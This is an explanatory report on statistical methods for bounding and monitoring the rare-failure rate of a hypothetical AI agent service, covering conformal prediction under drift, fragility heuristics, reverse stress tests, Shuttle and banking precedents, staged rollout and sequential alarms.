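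The method was also tested on 2,000 artificial values with a sudden jump in the tail, for which the true answer was known. For most ways of grouping the data, the 95% confidence interval from ordinary extreme-value fitting lay far below the true 1-in-1,000 level. The worst-case estimate stayed above the true level for every grouping, but was sometimes much too high.

### A guarantee that weakens by a stated amount

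Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's prediction that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its basic version, the analyst collects the model's errors on past cases, finds the size that about 90% of them do not exceed, and uses it as the margin for the next prediction. This works for any model, but the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If conditions drift over time, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

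Barber and colleagues work out how much of the guarantee remains. The analyst sets a weight for each past case in advance, usually giving recent cases more. If α is the chosen error rate, then:

actual error rate ≤ α + Σ w<sub>i</sub> × d<sub>i</sub>.

Here w<sub>i</sub> is past case i's share of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new case. The distance d<sub>i</sub> is the total variation distance between the original sequence of errors and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, d<sub>i</sub> is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two cases. If nothing has changed, every distance is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

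Barber and colleagues tested this on electricity data from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, aiming for 90% coverage. Standard conformal ranges contained the true value 85.2% of the time. Weighted ranges contained it 89.0% of the time and were about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove the drift, the standard method reached 89.9% coverage.

The guarantee is less useful for rare failures, because the same loss is added to the error rate however low that rate is. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 1 in 10,000 with each new case, and each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it. Barber and colleagues' formula for steady drift then limits the loss of coverage to 2 percentage points. A 90% guarantee becomes 88%, which many users could accept. A 99.99% guarantee, which matches the service's ceiling, becomes 97.99%, which allows 200 times as many errors.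 These weights also make the past cases count for only about 100 in total, so any range with nominal coverage of 99.99% would have to be infinitely wide.

Barber and colleagues acknowledge the problem with very low error rates and offer a second bound that multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it. This bound needs stronger assumptions about the kind of change. They also stress that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage if a new case comes from a distribution that does not resemble the old data at all.

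*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restate the guarantee and give the same advice about favouring recent data. The analyst can choose sensible weights without knowing the exact rate of drift, but needs a limit on the distances to quantify the loss.

### What can justify a small ambiguity set

Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic. In the payment example, the total variation bound allows a failure rate of about 1%, but the actual rate is about 0.02%. Unlike ordinary customers, attackers seek out the situations in which an agent fails, so the worst case may be close to the actual failure rate under deliberate misuse.

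A developer who finds the bound too high must justify a smaller ambiguity set. Controls on use are probably the best evidence, since the developer can enforce them. The company could limit its payment tool to few enough customers to keep payment tasks below 0.1% of runs, and it could block any payment above a fixed amount. The first control limits s in the mixture formula, and the second cuts off the tail of the loss distribution.

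Knowledge of the subject can also help. In their artificial example, Blanchet and Murthy used the fact that the average was finite to choose the order of the divergence. Records of earlier changes, such as OpenAI's comparison of misbehaviour rates across its model launches, are useful too, but a developer can rely on them only for similar changes.

A measured shift can understate the true one. Suppose the company sorts its requests into 20 topics and finds almost no change in the mix from one month to the next. Birghila and colleagues note that, for these divergences, grouping situations together can only reduce the measured value or leave it the same. The figure for 20 topics is therefore a lower limit on the true shift, but a safety case needs an upper limit. Angell and colleagues' reworded request was far more likely to get a harmful answer than the original, yet both would fall under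 the same topic, so the topic mix would not show a shift from one to the other.

The radius can't come from the old data alone. Blanchet and Murthy estimate theirs by comparing the fitted curve with the observations it was fitted to, which measures how badly the curve fits past data. In the rainfall example, the radius of 0.05 allows for a poor choice of curve, but not for a change in the climate after the last measurement. If the invented company estimated its radius the same way from ten times as many test runs, the radius would typically be smaller, but its customers would be just as likely to change their habits.

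A history of past shifts is better evidence, but there is usually little of it. Suppose the company has measured the shift in each of the last 12 months and never found one above its chosen radius. If it treats the months as independent trials, the method it used for its test runs gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the chance of a shift above that radius next month. The bound also assumes that next month's changes will be of the same kind as those in the record, which would be false if a new tool or a new group of attackers arrived.

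## Stress-testing the fitted parameters

An assessor who can't justify a limit on future shifts can still work out how wrong each assumption could be before the safety claim fails. They can start with the numbers fitted to data, such as the average and spread of a risk score. Developers usually put their best estimate of each number into the formula for the failure rate. For rare failures, this tends to give too low a rate, even if the estimates are right on average.

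### Why a best estimate gives too low a rate

Suppose the invented company's risk scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0, and a run fails seriously if its score exceeds 4. With a standard deviation of 1, about 3.2 runs in 100,000 fail, or 320 a month. Now suppose the company thinks standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally likely. The service has about 3 failures a month at 0.8 and about 4,300 at 1.2. The average is about 21 in 100,000, or 2,100 a month, which is nearly seven times the estimate for a standard deviation of 1 and twice the ceiling.

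The two errors don't cancel because the failure rate can't go below zero. A smaller spread removes at most 3.2 failures per 100,000 runs, while a larger one adds about 40. The expected number of failures in a month is 2,100 given what the company knows, although the true figure is near 3 or near 4,300. Even a 17% chance that the standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1 would raise the expected rate to the ceiling.

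For a normal curve, uncertainty about the spread raises the expected failure rate only when the threshold is more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre. If runs failed at scores above 1, a much more common event, the same uncertainty would lower the rate slightly, from 15.9% to 15.4%. A developer who checked the best-estimate method only on common failures would therefore not see that it underestimates the rate of rare ones.

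Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose the company expects either 150 or 450 serious failures next month, with equal chance. The expected number is 300, the same as if it were certain of 300. But if harm grows with the square of the number, perhaps because a backlog delays every repair, the expected harm is 25% higher:

(150² + 450²) ÷ 2 = 112,500, compared with 300² = 90,000.

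Clustering has a much larger effect. In the earlier example of a shared flaw, 100,000 failures occurred in one month out of 100, while 1,000 occurred every month when failures were independent. The totals are the same, but under this rule the clustered failures do 100 times as much harm.

### The fragility heuristic

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, turn this reasoning into a quick test. The analyst computes the harm at the estimated value of a parameter, then at equal steps above and below it, and compares the average of the outer two results with the middle one:

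H = ½ × [f(α + Δ) + f(α − Δ)] − f(α).

Here f is the harm, α is the estimate and Δ is the step. If H is zero, errors in the two directions cancel. If H is positive, the system is fragile, meaning that harm grows more than proportionally with the change and uncertainty itself raises expected harm. When f measures something good, such as a bank's capital, a negative H indicates fragility.

The table applies the test to the standard deviation of the company's risk scores. The middle value is always 320 failures a month.

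| Step | Failures a month at the lower value | At the higher value | Average | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 1,400 | 710 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4,300 | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| 0.3 | fewer than 1 | 10,500 | 5,200 | 4,900 |

Taleb and colleagues tried the heuristic on 12 large US banks, using a model of how each would fare in five years of almost no economic growth. One bank's capital ratio fell by 15.1 percentage points, the second-largest fall, while another's fell by only 2.8 points. The researchers then made credit growth, credit losses and income all somewhat worse, and afterwards better by the same amounts. The first bank lost a further 3.1 points in the worse case and regained 1.7 in the better one, while the second lost a further 10.9 and regained 4.2. An ordinary stress test had therefore made the second bank look much safer than it was.

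For the most fragile bank, changing the three factors together gave an H about four times the sum of the values from changing each one separately, so an analyst who tested one factor at a time would have missed most of the fragility. These results come from a model, and the paper doesn't check whether the banks it ranked as fragile later did worse.

The heuristic is supposed to work even when the model is wrong. Taleb and colleagues compare it to an inaccurate tape measure, which gets a child's height wrong but still shows whether the child is growing. They set conditions, including that losses have a single most common level and that the model's error doesn't change sign. A service with many quiet months and an occasional disastrous one doesn't meet the first condition.

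### The formal definition

The theory behind the test comes from Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. They measure outcomes so that lower is worse, and choose a centre Ω and a level K, far below it, at which serious harm begins. With f(x) now standing for the probability density of outcome x, they define:

s = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all x below Ω;

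ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, over all x below K;

fragility at K = ∂ξ/∂s.

Fragility is the rate at which ξ, the part of the downside spread that comes from the tail, grows when the spread increases. For the company's risk scores, with the sign reversed so that low scores are bad, a 1% increase in the spread raises ξ by about 18% when the threshold is 4. It would raise ξ by about 5% if the threshold were 2.

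Taleb and Douady prefer ξ to the probability of falling below K because ξ includes the size of the harm. Two agents might fall below K equally often, even though one sends duplicate refunds and the other deletes customers' records.

They also prove that an outcome is more fragile than the outside source of stress it depends on if it worsens at an increasing rate as the stress grows (strictly, the theorem weights this curvature across the whole downside). In their example, a government forecasts a deficit of 200 billion at 9% unemployment. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% and 550 billion at 10%, which average 312.5 billion, so a forecast that treats unemployment as fixed is too low by 112.5 billion.

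### What would break the service's claim

A reverse stress test assumes that the safety claim has failed and looks for the smallest change in assumptions that would cause the failure. The invented service's test record gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, and the service's ceiling is 10 in 100,000. Each row of the table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Point at which the bound reaches the ceiling |
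|---|---|
| No situation becomes much more likely than in testing | Dangerous situations become 3.3 times as likely |
| No new kind of traffic | 0.14% of runs are new and fail 5% of the time |
| The overall mix hardly moves | A total variation distance of 7 in 100,000 |
| Test runs are independent | A correlation of 0.024 within groups of 100 similar runs |
| Markers notice serious failures | They notice only 30% of them |
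| Old test runs still describe the service | Only 30% of them do |

The first three rows follow from the divergence and mixture bounds, and would change if the company had more evidence. With a bound of 1 in 100,000, dangerous situations could become ten times as likely before the service reached its ceiling, but the limit on total variation would rise only from 7 to 9 in 100,000. Further testing therefore protects well against changes that multiply existing failures, but very little against changes that add new ones.

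Smaller changes can also combine. If dangerous situations became twice as likely and 0.08% of traffic were new, with a 5% failure rate, the service would reach its ceiling, although either change alone would leave it below.

### Judging whether a change is plausible

The assessor still has to decide which of these changes could happen, and converting them into runs helps. New traffic of 0.14% is 14,000 runs a month, which one large customer might bring. A total variation distance of 7 in 100,000 corresponds to 700 runs, or about three minutes of normal use, and an attacker with a script could send that many. Both changes are plausible, so the company would need controls to rule them out, such as a limit on the runs a new account can start before someone reviews it.

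Past changes give some guide to the factor of 3.3. OpenAI measured rises almost as large, of 3.2-fold, in two misbehaviour rates between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Those rises reflected changes in the chatbot's behaviour, not in its users' requests, but multiplying the failure rate by 3.3 has the same effect whatever the cause. Past changes are a poor guide to attackers or new tools, though the company at least knows about its own tools in advance.

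The assessor should probably write down which changes count as plausible before seeing the breaking points. Someone who already knows that the safety case fails at a factor of 3.3 may find it easy to argue that 3.5 is unrealistic.

### Shared flaws, other curves and longer records

Changing one fitted number leaves the rest of the model in place, so a stress test should also vary the assumptions around it.

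Suppose an update gives all copies of the agent a flaw that makes 1% of runs fail seriously. The service would use up its monthly allowance of 1,000 failures in about seven hours. If every run failed, the allowance would last just over four minutes. The company can compare these times with how quickly it could notice the problem and switch the agent off, even if it doesn't know how likely such a flaw is. Releasing the update to 1% of customers first would extend the seven hours to a month.

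Banks had a similar problem in 2007 and 2008. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* (2010) finds that 64% of downgrades of structured securities in those two years involved securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a speech he gave as a director of the Bank of England, Haldane (2009) observes that correlations between asset prices approach one in a crisis. When he recalculated the risk of UK banks assuming that other institutions were under stress at the same time, the median risk rose by about 40%.

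Varying the spread of a normal curve is a poor substitute for trying another family of curves, because two curves can match on nearly all the data and still differ in the tail. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, for example, has heavier tails than the normal curve. When it is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, about 2.5% of scores exceed 2, compared with 2.3% for the normal curve. But 178 scores in 100,000 exceed 4, which is 56 times as many as under the normal curve and would mean 17,800 serious failures a month. Averaging normal curves with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 puts only 21 scores in 100,000 above 4.

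Taleb and Douady recommend directly varying the parameter that controls the tail. In the earlier extreme-value example, the fitted shape parameter was 0 and the predicted rate was 0.0002 failures a month. Lowering the parameter by 0.2 rules out such failures, and raising it by 0.2 increases the predicted rate to 32 a month, so the average of the two predictions is about 16 a month.

One way to stress-test a fitted parameter is to refit it to a different stretch of data. Haldane's speech is largely about risk models fitted to an unusually calm period. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane calculates that, under a normal distribution, a daily loss of even 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe, and he concludes that the models were wrong.

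Over the long run, the standard deviation of UK economic growth had been four times larger than in the decade before the crisis, and that of inflation seven times larger. Regulators required banks to simulate a stress that happens once in 25 years. The worst growth figure in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, but a one-in-25-year figure over the full historical record was −3.8%. Relying on the calm decade caused the largest errors for extreme events. Insurance against any fall in UK share prices would have been about 45% too cheap if priced on that decade, while insurance that paid out only after a fall of 50% would have been about 90% too cheap.

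The invented company can't look further back, because it has only one test campaign. But it can ask what happens if only the latest 25% of its runs still resemble real use. With only those 25,000 runs, the bound is 12 in 100,000, which is above the ceiling.

### The Space Shuttle's failure estimates

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes NASA as relying on careful design rather than quantitative risk analysis, so the managers' number may not have come from any data.

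Formal analyses disagreed widely too. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) show predicted risks from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. They compare these with *Shuttle Risk Progression*, in which Teri Hamlin and colleagues used the experience of the whole programme to estimate how dangerous each flight had been. The estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12, which also comes from a model and may be somewhat high. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of the first 24 flights all returning safely, as they did, would have been about 12%.

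Benjamin and colleagues then remove what engineers learned from the fatal Challenger and Columbia accidents. In hindsight, the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known risks would have predicted. Most of the difference came from dangers that the two accidents later revealed.

NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank to comply with a directive. As a result, more debris struck the Shuttle, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. Foam from the tank later caused the loss of Columbia. An analyst would not have found this increase in risk by varying the failure rates of known components by a few per cent.

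The nuclear industry provides a rougher comparison. A 1975 study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000, which is four times the predicted rate. Three accidents are limited evidence, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%.

From these records and others, Benjamin and colleagues suggest margins for risks that analysts have missed or underrated. A new system developed without much time pressure or new technology might have about twice the calculated risk. For a system developed with both, and with safety given no priority over cost or schedule, they suggest five times the calculated risk, or ten times in extreme cases. After at least 125 uses in which the risk has levelled off, they add no margin. They acknowledge that most of their data come from spaceflight.

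A factor of five would raise the invented service's rate from 3 to 15 in 100,000. That may be too harsh, because the Shuttle figures correct analyses built up from separate components, while the company tested its whole agent and would have caught some of the interactions those analyses miss. Still, a factor based on past errors is easier to defend than a round number chosen for convenience.

### How much depends on the tester

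The result can depend on the size of the step. In the table of standard deviations, a step of 0.1 leaves the average below the ceiling of 1,000 failures a month, but a step of 0.2 raises it to twice the ceiling. Taleb and colleagues base their steps on how much each factor has varied in the past, which brings back the problem of a record that is too short or too calm. They let the analyst choose where to look for curvature and accept that there is no obvious rule for when to stop.

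A test close to the estimate can also miss a sharp rise in harm further away. Suppose the company's support staff can easily fix up to 1,000 failures a month, but lose control of the backlog beyond that. Harm is proportional to failures at 150, 300 and 450, so H is zero and the service looks robust. Larger equal steps don't help, because the lower value can't go below zero, which limits the higher one to 600. The company has to test the 1,000 threshold directly.

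The heuristic also cannot find a factor that the model leaves out, as Taleb and Douady concede. They claim that it outperforms other common risk measures, but they support this with theorems and examples, not with a comparison on past failures.

The people running a stress test may not want it to be severe. Haldane recalls a meeting at which officials asked banks why their stress scenarios were so mild. One participant answered that staff had no incentive to show management a severe scenario, since in a shock that large they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. A reverse stress test makes severe scenarios harder to avoid because the analyst can't choose one that the system survives. The analyst can still dismiss the result as implausible, which is a reason to have someone outside the team judge it.

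Despite these limits, a stress test can show that a claim depends on an unchecked assumption, and how much evidence would be enough to check it. For example, before the company connects its agent to payment systems, it can calculate the highest failure rate on payment tasks that would keep the whole service under its ceiling. If those tasks make up 1% of runs, that rate is 0.7%. About 425 payment runs without a serious failure would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the agent stays within this limit. An agent that fails on 1 payment in 50, as in the earlier example, would pass such a test only about once in 5,000 attempts.

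## Tracking a changing failure rate after release

Each month of use gives the hypothetical company a hundred times as many runs as its whole test campaign. It can monitor these runs for changes that would invalidate its safety claim. But if the failure rate is changing, older runs reflect a rate that no longer applies, and the company has to decide how much weight to give them.

A product's failure rate can change after release even if the product stays the same. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only if an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so this failure became more likely as they grew more skilled.

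### Three ways to model a changing rate

If failures are rare and independent and nothing changes, they follow a Poisson process with a constant rate. Schäbe and Braband point out that once the software changes, an analyst needs a version of the process in which the rate varies over time, and has to decide how it varies.

A trend model assumes that the failure rate rises or falls by the same percentage each month. The analyst fits two numbers, the starting rate and the monthly change, and must extend the fitted trend to predict future rates.

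In a change-point model, the failure rate jumps on one date and is constant before and after it. The model's parameters are the two rates and the date. If the company knows the date because it updated the agent that day, it can estimate the new rate from the later runs alone, though this leaves it with less data. If it has to estimate the date from the data, it may find a jump that never happened, because it is choosing the date with the largest apparent change from many possible dates.

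Discounting gives old runs less weight, for example half as much for each month that passes. The analyst has to specify how quickly data go out of date, but not how the rate changes. The estimate lags behind changes in the rate. If the rate jumps from 3 to 10 in 100,000, an estimate that halves the weights each month reaches 6.5 after one month and 9.1 after three. Discounting also limits how low the upper bound on the rate can go. With the same monthly halving and 10 million runs a month, the weighted total never exceeds 20 million runs, so the bound can't fall below about 1.5 in 10 million, even after years without a failure.

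The table applies these models to a company that has seen the same number of failures in each of six months. It gives 95% intervals for the expected number in month 12.

| Model | After 300 failures every month | After 3 failures every month |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 286 to 314 | 1.8 to 4.7 |
| Weight halves each month | 280 to 320 | 1.4 to 5.7 |
| Rate changed at the start of month 6 | 267 to 336 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
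| Steady trend | 237 to 379 | 0.3 to 31 |

Only the trend model lets the rate keep changing until month 12, and its intervals are the widest. Its estimate is still usable with 300 failures a month, but with 3 a month the interval is so wide that the company can't know whether to expect almost no failures or one a day.

Even plentiful data leave a trend uncertain. Suppose the service's failure rate has reached 3 in 100,000 after growing by 8% a month. If that growth continues, the rate will be 7.6 in 100,000 a year later, which is under the ceiling. At 11% a month, it would be 10.5 in 100,000, which is over it. With six months of data and about 300 failures a month, the company could estimate the monthly growth only to within about 3 percentage points, so it couldn't tell whether the rate would exceed the ceiling.

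Analysts can also include a trend in an extreme-value model. *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) describes letting the curve's location, roughly its centre, depend on something that changes over time, preferably a physical cause rather than the date itself. For the invented agent, the cause might be the share of runs that involve payments.

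Such models often hold the shape parameter fixed. *A novel statistical workflow for nonstationary modelling of successive Fréchet extremes* (2025) does so, though it says the assumption may be presumptuous. In the earlier example of risk scores, moving the whole curve up by one point makes a serious failure 2.7 times as likely, while changing the shape from 0 to 0.2 makes it over 100,000 times as likely. A model that lets the centre move but keeps the shape fixed can therefore miss the more dangerous kind of change.

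### The dispute over flood risk

Hydrologists have argued since 2008 about whether to model change in this way. Engineers design flood defences from records of past floods, which assumes that natural systems fluctuate within an unchanging range. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argue that climate change has made this assumption untenable. They wanted planners to stop relying on it at a time when the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades.

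The assumption of stationarity is hard to give up in practice. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all depend on it and may be biased if it is false. Only average sea level is routinely allowed to change over time in these calculations. A companion report, *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding*, calls for a practical time-varying method that would reduce the uncertainty of estimates from a single site.

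In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) object that a stationary process also changes all the time. A river can have wet decades and dry ones while the probabilities behind them stay the same. In their view, analysts should call a process nonstationary only if they can predict its change deterministically, which they usually can't. Even when analysts can explain a past change, such as the growth of a city, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would have them first adjust the old records to represent future conditions, then use a stationary model broad enough to cover all the remaining variability.

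In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) re-examined three published examples from American rivers and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They found that a time-varying model must hold for the whole future life of the structure, so analysts need a well-defined mechanism behind the change. If analysts only fit a trend to the record, the choice of model adds uncertainty, and the predictions may be no more credible than those of a stationary model. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that long records contain many local trends that later reverse, and that a deterministic projection can give an illusion of certainty.

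Milly and colleagues answered their critics in 2015 in *On Critiques of “Stationarity is Dead”*, accepting some points and disputing others. They define stationarity formally, as a property of a random process, so a record of past floods can't show by itself whether the process is stationary. An apparent trend in a short record could be a long swing of a stationary process or the start of a lasting change.

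For an AI service, the critics' rule works well for planned changes. A company that is about to add a payment tool knows the cause and the date, so it can test payment tasks, reweight its old results and treat the new mix as stationary. If the failure rate rises slowly for six months and nobody knows why, the company has little reason to assume either that the rise will continue for another year or that the rate will fall back. But it doesn't have to forecast a decade ahead as a dam builder does, because it can change or withdraw the agent within hours.

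### Evidence from an earlier version

Developers who frequently update their agents would like to use the old version's record as evidence for the new one. Engineers call this a proven-in-use argument. Schäbe and Braband take the strict view that a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.

Software's failure rate can change after release even if the software doesn't. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4, and engineers tested it less because it had already worked on the older rocket. Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, which produced a value that the software couldn't convert, and the computers crashed. Ariane 4 flew 116 times up to 2003. If the subsystem worked every time, as Schäbe and Braband assume, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability on Ariane 4 would be about 2.5% per flight. *Bootstrapping confidence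 in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts the control system's probability of destroying the vehicle at 100% on Ariane 5.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much an old record can support. Suppose an assessor knows the old system's failure rate p exactly and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. Then:

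highest expected failure rate of the new system = 1 − c × (1 − p).

If the hypothetical agent's old version failed in 3 of every 100,000 runs and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the ceiling. It is this high because the remaining 1% of doubt allows for a version that fails every time. Without new tests, the assessor would have to be 99.993% sure to bring the expected rate down to the ceiling.

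A short test campaign rules out such extreme cases. By the same worst-case reasoning, 1,000 failure-free runs of the new version reduce its expected failure rate from 1% to 3.4 in 100,000. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, the expected rate after those runs is 6.9 in 100,000. However, 1,000 runs are unlikely to detect a rate just above the ceiling, so an assessor who starts out 90% sure can be only about 91% confident after the runs that the new version meets the ceiling.

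Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one. The resulting estimate can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly better. Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail once in 100,000 runs or once in 100, and the new one is equally likely to fail once in 100,000 or once in 1,000, so it is never worse. After 1,000 clean runs, the old prior gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, while the correct one gives 28 in 100,000. The estimates differ because a system that fails once in 100 runs would almost certainly have failed by then, but one that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure.

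The same kind of argument can justify using evidence from one setting in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Bad conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.

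In an invented case calculated by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor who has seen 200 failure-free summer driving scenarios can justify at least 84.4% confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raise this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the confidence it can justify has a limit that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. They leave changes to the car's own software for later work.

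### Increasing use in steps

A developer can also gather evidence from the new version itself, by starting with little use and adding more as the record grows. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think that airliner certification already works this way. The rules say that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. That life may include 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests might provide 1,000. If p is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q is its failure probability per flight if it does, then:

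probability of no failure in n flights = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

The result never falls below p, however many flights there are. Reviewers who are 99% confident that the software has no dangerous faults can therefore be at least 99% confident that it will get through its whole life without a dangerous failure. They also want some protection in case it does have faults, and 1,000 test flights aren't enough to provide that protection for a billion real flights. But those tests may be enough for a few aircraft over six months. If the six months pass without a failure, the longer record can support another six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues offer this as a theory of what certifiers do, and propose asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

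Bishop and colleagues work out how large each step can be. Suppose the invented company adds a simple mechanism that blocks any attempt to delete a customer's account, and is 92% confident that the mechanism has no flaws. After a clean record of any length, it can allow five times as many further runs with 95% confidence that no deletion will get through. After 100,000 clean test runs, it can therefore allow 500,000 more. If those are clean too, it has 600,000 clean runs and can allow another 3 million, and then 18 million if those are also clean. The total risk over the three steps is at most 8%, rather than the 15% that adding three 5% risks would give, because a deletion can get through only if the mechanism has a flaw.

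When a fleet grows, past safe driving justifies a shorter period of future driving. One year of safe driving justifies another five if the number of vehicles stays constant, but only about 1.45 if the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the period for which it can be confident drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. A manufacturer that anticipates this drop can reduce it by raising production in two stages.

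These calculations require substantial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and Bishop and colleagues don't expect that for self-driving cars on public roads. For a short pilot, they substitute a belief that the accident rate is very low. An assessor who has 80% confidence in a rate of at most 1 accident in 100 million km, and wants 90% confidence in each step, can allow three times the past distance in the next step. For example, a month with one test car justifies three cars the next month and nine the month after. They consider the approximation acceptable for about 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 km a month.

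Early steps are most useful for finding out that a safety analysis was badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in slides for an engineering workshop, imagines an analysis that puts the probability of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission and deserves 90% confidence. If the true probability is otherwise 1 in 100, the expected value is:

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000.

After 500 missions without a mishap, the expected failure rate would be about 7 in a million. Strigini also suggests defending a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main analysis is wrong, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. That would reduce the expected failure rate before the first mission to about 1 in 100,000.

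All of this assumes the failure probability stays fixed from step to step. For an AI service, each expansion may bring in customers who ask for different things, so the first 100,000 runs may not resemble the next 500,000. If the company admits customers at random from its waiting list, the early users will resemble the later ones from that list, but they won't represent attackers who become interested only once the service is popular.

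### How long an alarm takes

When a rate rises, the company needs to notice. A standard method, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses after every run. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the normal failure rate and p<sub>1</sub> the raised one. After n runs with k failures, the likelihood ratio is:

(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k</sup> × [(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n−k</sup>.

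It measures how much better the raised rate explains the record. Suppose the normal rate is 3 in 100,000, the raised rate is the ceiling of 10 in 100,000, and the alarm goes off at a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 3.3, and each successful run shrinks it by 0.007%. If the rate has really risen, the average number of runs until the alarm is roughly:

log(1,000) ÷ [p<sub>1</sub> × log(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>) − (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)].

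The table gives the result for several rises, with the alarm set for each one.

| Rise in the failure rate | Runs until the alarm | Failures by then | Time at 10 million runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 in 100,000 | 137,000 | 14 | 10 hours |
| 3 to 6 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 36 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 4.9 million | 5 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion | 4.9 billion | 5 | 41 years |

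If the service's rate rises to the ceiling, the company finds out the same day, after 14 failures instead of the usual 4. If the failures are duplicate refunds, it can reverse them and switch the agent off.

If the failure rate rises tenfold, the alarm sounds after about five failures, whatever the starting rate. If each failure is a catastrophe, the developer learns that the risk has increased only after about five catastrophes. The developer could set the alarm to sound after one, but a single failure gives a ratio of at most 10 to 1, which is weak evidence of a change. A developer would act after one catastrophe whatever the ratio, and by then the harm would already have happened. Monitoring for failures therefore suits frequent, reversible harm, but comes too late for the rarest and worst kind.

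The ten-hour figure also depends on someone recognising every failure at once. If the company's markers notice only 30% of serious failures, the alarm takes about 33 hours to go off, by which time about 46 failures have occurred. An alarm set to detect a rise of one size may also miss a smaller rise. With these settings, the ratio tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 5.8 in 100,000.

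### Alarms that remain valid at any time

A company that monitors a live service checks the data repeatedly, which invalidates ordinary tests. If it tested each day's runs separately at the usual 5% level, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem. If the rate is still normal, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often the company checks and whenever it stops. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939, and statisticians have recently built many new tests on it, often under the name "e-processes".

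These tests also work when the company doesn't know what the new rate will be. It can average the likelihood ratios for several possible rates, such as 6, 10 and 30 in 100,000, and the guarantee still holds. In the worst case, detecting a rise to 10 in 100,000 takes 159,000 runs with the averaged ratio, instead of the 137,000 needed by a test for that rate alone.

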